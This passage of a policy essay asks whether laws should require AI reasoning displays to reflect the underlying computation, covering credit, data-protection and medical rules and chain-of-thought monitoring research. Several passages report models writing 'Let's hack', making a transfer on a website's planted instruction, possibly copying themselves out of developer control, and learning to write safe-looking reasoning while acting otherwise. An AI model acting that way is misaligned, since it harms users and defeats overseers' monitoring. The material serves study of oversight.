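Users cannot verify any of this themselves. The Act requires independent audits of the largest platforms and gives the European Commission power to supervise them.

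### Medical software that a clinician can check

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some medical decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must give its recommendations to health professionals, not patients, and must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also let professionals "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software when they diagnose or treat a patient.

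The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The agency recommends giving clinicians a plain-language description of the software's logic, the data behind it and the results of studies that tested it, along with the relevant facts about the patient and any that are missing.

Suppose a program recommends a lower dose of digitalis because the patient's potassium is low, and cites the medical guideline for this. A doctor can look up the potassium level, read the guideline and decide whether the advice is sound, all without a record of what the program did. The description of the software's logic covers its general method, not the steps it ran in a particular case.

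A medical recommendation is harder to check than an integral, because a doctor who confirms the stated basis may still miss a reason against the advice. The doctor also needs the time and knowledge to do the review. Software that fails the test is still legal, but the FDA may regulate it as a device, and the manufacturer may then have to show by other means that it is safe and effective.

### What each rule requires

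| Rule | What must be true | Level of detail | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (US credit) | The reasons are factors the lender actually used | A few main factors, without how or why they counted | Regulators and courts, from the lender's records |
| GDPR, after the 2025 ruling | The explanation describes the procedure and principles actually applied | Which data the company used and how, in plain terms | The person, in part; an authority or court where there are secrets |
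| AI Act, Article 86 | The explanation gives the AI system's role and the decision's main elements | Not yet settled | Authorities and courts, once the right has practical effect |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | The stated parameters are the recommender's main ones | The system as a whole, not each recommendation | The authorities, and auditors for the largest platforms |
| US medical software exemption | The stated basis supports the recommendation | Enough for a professional to review it independently | The clinician, for each recommendation |

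None of these rules requires a complete execution trace, and the European ruling rejects such a trace as an explanation for the person affected. The two credit rules require the stated reasons to match what the system used. The medical exemption depends on the reader being able to judge the advice on its merits. A loan applicant is in a weaker position than a doctor, because the reasons for a refusal lie in the lender's process, and the applicant has no independent way to learn them.

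### What this means for chatbots

None of these rules requires the reasoning a general chatbot shows to match the computation that produced its answer. The credit and data protection rules cover particular decisions about people, which a chatbot doesn't make when it helps someone solve an integral or plan a holiday. Article 27 covers recommender systems. The 2026 amendment anticipates that an AI system could qualify as a very large online platform, but even then Article 27 would require only a general account of how the system selects what to recommend, not a faithful account of how it produced each answer.

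The transparency rules in Article 50 of the AI Act cover chatbots. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the rules that have applied since 2 August 2026 include those for AI that interacts directly with people and for AI that generates synthetic content. These rules are meant to let people know that they are dealing with a machine or looking at its output. A chatbot could comply with them while displaying reasoning that had nothing to do with its answer.

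The legal position changes when an organization uses the same language model to make a decision that the law covers. If an American bank has a model assess loan applications, Regulation B applies to the reasons in the bank's refusal letter. The bank could not safely copy those reasons from the model's reasoning text, which may leave out a fact that affected the decision, such as the postcode. It would have to test which facts the decision depended on. A European bank that left the decision entirely to the model would have to explain the procedure it actually applied, and could not refuse on the grounds that a language model is too complicated to explain.

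## Should reasoning displays be required to reflect the computation?

No current law requires a chatbot's displayed reasoning to match its computation, but lawmakers could write one. They would first have to decide what a company must do to comply, because "faithful" reasoning could mean several things, some much easier to test than others.

### Four possible requirements

A *generation rule* would make companies produce the display from the computation itself. Moore and Paris set this standard for expert systems when they ruled out text written in advance. An inspector could check compliance by reading the code that produces the display, or by changing one of the program's rules and seeing whether the display changes.

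A *factor rule* would forbid a display from citing a factor that did not matter or omitting one that was decisive. An inspector would check this by changing a factor and running the system again. Cited factors are easy to test because the display lists them, but an omitted factor could be anything in the input, and an inspector might not think to test postcodes, for example. A language model's output is also partly random, so each test needs many runs. Suppose a model refuses an applicant in 70 of 100 runs with the real postcode and in 40 of 100 with a different one. The postcode clearly matters, but the law would have to define what counts as decisive.

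A *label rule* would require companies only to describe the display accurately, for example as "a second model's summary of text generated before the answer". An inspector could check the label against the company's software. Finding out whether users understand the label would take an experiment.

A *soundness rule* would require the displayed argument to be correct, even if the system reached its answer another way. Software can check algebraic arguments, but in most other subjects experts would have to check the premises and look for omitted evidence.

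The four rules give different verdicts on displays from earlier sections:

| Rule | MYCIN's rule trace | Steps for an integral | "Because you watched X" | Summary of reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Passes: it translates the rules the program used | Usually fails: a separate program writes the steps | Passes only if the recommender compared the two films | Fails: the reasoning text is output, not a record of the computation |
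| Factor | Passes if the doctor asks enough questions to see the whole chain | Hardly applies: the problem is the only input | Passes if removing X changes the recommendation and nothing else was decisive | Unknown without tests, and hint tests often find omissions |
| Label | Passes | "How one could find the answer" passes; "how that answer was found" usually fails | Fails if a simpler recommender added the reason afterwards | Passes if users can see what wrote it and from what |
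| Soundness | May fail: a program can apply a bad rule faithfully | Passes if every step is valid under the stated conditions | Hard to apply to a matter of taste | Checkable in mathematics, much harder for a diagnosis |

The generation rule suits MYCIN but not a language model. To comply, a company would have to publish every number from every layer, which would help almost nobody.

### The case for fidelity

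A correct answer can hide faulty reasoning that people need to find. Nwadike and colleagues argue that a model's test score does little to help developers find out why it got a particular question right or wrong. The model may have worked out a correct answer or memorized it from its training data.

The reasoning text can also reveal misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of models that wrote "Let's hack" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A bank's log would show the transfer but not that a website had planted the instruction.

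An auditor can find some faults by changing the inputs, without any display of reasoning. But the auditor has to suspect a fault before testing for it, and reasoning text can help in deciding what to test. It can help even if it is incomplete, as Korbak and his co-authors accept it is. Their examples are a reason to keep the raw text available to auditors, but a weaker reason to promise every user a faithful account.

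Fidelity also matters because a satisfying text can hide a fault. In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, when participants said the raw reasoning text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they judged 87 percent of the answers correct, although only about 55 percent were. When they did not find the text helpful, they were more sceptical, and 67 percent of their judgments were accurate, compared with 56 percent when they did. The feeling of understanding was therefore a poor guide to whether an answer was correct. The comparison doesn't show that this feeling caused the mistakes, because the participants' own ratings defined the groups.

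But the text in this example was the raw reasoning, the least processed display in the experiment. A faithful account protects readers only if it shows the fault and they can recognize it. The law students recognized the fault when they saw that a bail model used race, but someone reading pages of unfamiliar chemistry often can't spot one.

The company that develops a system controls its display and gains when users accept the system's answers and come back. Wick began his case for making explanation a primary task of expert systems by noting that users' acceptance depended critically on explanation. Palod and colleagues speculate that language models write overly persuasive explanations because developers train them to satisfy users.

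A company that gives misleading explanations for its film recommendations may lose customers, because people find out whether they liked the films. But a refused loan applicant seldom learns that the stated reason was false, so the market can't correct such explanations, and someone outside the company has to test them.

### The case against

The most obvious objection is that nobody could read the full computation. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's point that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, which would then be unnecessary, so any shorter explanation has to leave something out. This is a strong argument against a strict generation rule, but the factor rule requires disclosing only what changed the result. Rudin prefers models that people can understand without a separate explanation.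 A bank can use one, such as a scorecard, but nobody has a readable model that can do what a chatbot does.

A second objection is that users would do better with an argument they can check. *Position*, by Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University, argues that trust should come from having the user or independent software verify the answer. This works for an integral but not for a loan refusal, because the reasons for the refusal lie in the bank's process.

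Kambhampati's group also has evidence that reasoning text can help a model even when its content is wrong. They trained networks to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how a standard algorithm, A*, searched it, and the resulting path. They then trained other networks on records swapped between mazes, so that each record was unrelated to its maze. These networks did as well as the first ones or better. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped records, which suggests that the networks benefited from the records' consistent pattern and not from what they meant.

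The result shows that intermediate text can be useful without being meaningful. But these networks had learned only about mazes, and a chatbot trained on human writing may still use its words much as people do.

Making the reasoning text readable may also reduce a model's accuracy. DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning text. According to *Position*, the model's answers became less accurate after the company retrained it on curated English text.

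The most serious objection is that requiring faithful-looking text could make the text less faithful. Korbak and his co-authors explain that developers mostly reward a reasoning model for its final answer, so training does not directly push the reasoning text to look good. If developers rewarded text that looked safe or tidy, the model might learn to write such text while its answers still depended on something else. The pressure can also be indirect. Raters may prefer answers that come with pleasant reasoning, and training the answers can change the reasoning because the same network produces both.

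The paper takes no position on whether companies should show users the raw text. Users might report problems they noticed, but companies would be tempted to clean up the text to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment.

This danger is greatest under a soundness rule, because the easiest way to comply would be to train the text to resemble a good argument. Forcing companies to publish raw text would create a similar temptation, while a label rule would create hardly any. Under a factor rule, a company might train its model on the inspectors' test cases, so inspectors would have to keep the cases secret and change them often. A company can also avoid some of the pressure by keeping the raw text for auditors and giving users a separate summary, which it can polish without training the model to polish its reasoning.

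### Do people reconstruct their reasons too?

Perhaps it is unfair to demand real reasons from software if people can't give them either. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. When asked why they did something, they name a cause that seems plausible. They are right if the real cause was noticeable and plausible, but even then they have inferred it rather than observed it.

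In one experiment in their review, people who had received painful electric shocks during a learning task had to repeat it. The experimenters gave some of them a good reason, such as the importance of the research, and others a poor one. Those given the poor reason learned better the second time and their skin reacted less to the shocks, as if the shocks hurt less, but they did not report significantly less pain. In another experiment, people wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had freely chosen to write them moved towards the essay's position, then reported that they had held the new opinion all along.

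These people failed to notice a change in themselves, which is quite different from being unable to explain why they refused a loan. Adair and Spinner also questioned the evidence as a whole in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), concluding that the review was selective and that its data could reflect what participants thought the experimenters expected.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a more philosophical objection to how others have used the earlier paper's best-known study, in which shoppers explained their choice among identical pairs of stockings. It argues that sceptics have confused a decision process with its causes. A shopper could be aware of deciding without knowing what caused the preference. This distinction may defend introspection against the sceptics, but it doesn't help the loan applicant, who wants to know what caused the decision.

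In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) called the earlier paper perhaps the most cited article in recent consciousness studies, but found no experimental programme that continued its work. Johansson's experiments provide more direct evidence. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then secretly gave them the other picture and asked them to justify their choice. According to Peters, most did not notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

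So people sometimes invent reasons without knowing it, although these experiments don't establish how often. Philosophers disagree about what this implies for machines. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that we hold machines to a higher standard than people. Human officials usually justify a decision in a few sentences about their goals and beliefs, and nobody asks for a record of their brain activity. Yet a loan officer may be swayed by an applicant's smart clothes without realizing it. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but think it should resemble the explanations people give rather than describe the system's "architectural innards".

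The double standard may arise because people wrongly believe they understand human decisions. According to the science writer Emma Young (2022), Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think this is partly why people object to opaque algorithms.

Several philosophers defend a higher standard for machines. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) use the example of a Boeing 737 Max crash that killed 189 people. The plane's stabilizing software pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor sent it the wrong angle. Saying that the software "believed" the plane was climbing would not reveal the design fault, which was the system's heavy reliance on one sensor. Engineers can inspect and change software much more easily than a brain, and people are responsible for its design.

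Peters argues that stating reasons for a decision influences a person's later decisions, while explanations from a separate program don't influence the model they describe. A manager who tells a rejected applicant that experience was decisive has made a kind of commitment, and colleagues will object if the manager then ignores experience in the next case.

This applies less well to a language model, because its reasoning text is part of the input for its answer. A reason it has written can affect the rest of the same conversation. But if a bank starts a new conversation for every applicant, the model has no record of the reason it gave the previous applicant, so that reason doesn't constrain its decision about the next.

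Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, adds that hidden human processes are relatively stable and similar from person to person, while AI systems change quickly and may discriminate in new ways. This is plausible, though Hill gives no measurements. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) avoids the comparison by arguing that opaque decisions threaten people's control over their own lives whether a human or a machine makes them.

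American credit law requires a lender to give its actual reasons even when an employee made the decision. The comparison with human decision-makers is a good argument against requiring software to show its full computation, but it does little to justify false reasons. Software can also be tested more reliably, because an inspector can rerun a loan model with only the postcode changed, whereas a loan officer who sees the same file twice will probably remember it.

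### What researchers and companies want now

Korbak's 2025 paper makes the best-known case for keeping reasoning text readable. Its authors include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, writing in their own names. They think the most dangerous acts, such as a model secretly copying itself out of its developer's control, would probably require planning over many steps. In the usual design of language models, a long enough chain of steps has to pass through the text, where a monitoring program can read it. They want developers to measure how well monitoring works, publish the results and consider them before training or releasing a model.

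*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (October 2025) states that advanced models must keep producing reasoning text that others can monitor, or developers must train another model to translate whatever replaces it. Developers would also have to show that a model could not cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning. This has become harder to show, since GPT-6 Astra can do much more without written reasoning than OpenAI's earlier models could.

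*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a test that is easy to run, in which another language model scores the text for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed for the answer). A regulator could not rely on these scores alone to check compliance, because a clear and complete argument can still omit an input that influenced the result, such as a postcode.

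Kambhampati's group wants people to stop treating this text as reasoning. *Position* recommends that training shape the text only to improve the answers, even if it no longer resembles language, and calls it ill-advised to show users human-sounding text that may create false confidence. The paper also calls it ironic that other researchers now plead with companies to keep the text interpretable.

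Both camps accept that the text is an incomplete guide to the computation, and neither asks companies to show it to the public. They disagree about whether the information it still carries is worth protecting. If Kambhampati's advice makes models more accurate but their text unreadable, auditors will no longer be able to catch a sentence like the one about the money transfer. Checking answers would not replace reading the text, because an agent can complete its task correctly and do something harmful on the way.

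The developers have shown their position mostly through what they do. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic give customers summaries at most. OpenAI also publishes test results on how well its models' reasoning text can reveal what influenced an answer. Publishing these results is close to what Korbak and his co-authors asked for, but it gives users no assurance about the summaries they read.

### An engineer, a student, a patient and a regulator

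An engineer who has to repair a system needs to know the steps it took. For an expert system, a rule trace shows those steps. For a language model, the engineer needs the raw reasoning text, the ability to edit it and rerun the model, and sometimes the numbers inside the network. A sound argument for the right answer would not help with the repair, just as a good account of how planes stay level would not have revealed the reliance on one sensor.

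A student learning to integrate needs valid steps that a person could follow, so the soundness rule is the right one here. The steps should also carry a label that does not present them as the software's own method. This label matters when the student starts judging how far to trust the software on problems where it shows no steps.

A patient's needs are more mixed. Suppose a program advises against an operation and displays a sound medical argument about the risks, but the decisive factor was the patient's age. A doctor could check the argument and agree with it. The patient might accept the risks but object to age being the decisive factor, and can't do so without knowing that it was. The factor rule therefore matters whenever the patient's values could change the decision.

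No display of a program's reasoning is enough for a patient who lacks the medical knowledge to judge it. In the exam experiment, participants who had no idea how to solve a problem still misjudged 41 percent of the AI's answers after reading its raw reasoning text. The patient would learn more from a record of how often the program's advice was right in similar cases.

Explanations can help lawmakers write workable rules, let people discover and challenge harm, and support oversight, according to *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023). A regulator who uses a reasoning display for oversight should test whether it reflects the computation, which requires access to the system and the power to rerun decisions.

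An article on the legal site Verfassungsblog argues that public authorities should keep the existing human standard when AI helps them decide, giving their reasons in ordinary language and remaining fully responsible for the decision. That is sensible, since citizens can't appeal against a table of network weights, but an official can sign a well-written reason without knowing that a different factor produced the result. The authority should therefore test its stated reasons before sending them.

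A regulator could reasonably require accurate labels for chatbots in general now, because labels are easy to add and inspect and are unlikely to distort training. The factor rule is worth the extra effort when a system's output decides something about a person, such as a loan or a medical treatment. Requiring every chatbot to display its actual computation would be a mistake, because companies could comply only by publishing something unreadable, and a looser version of the rule would reward them for text that only looks faithful.
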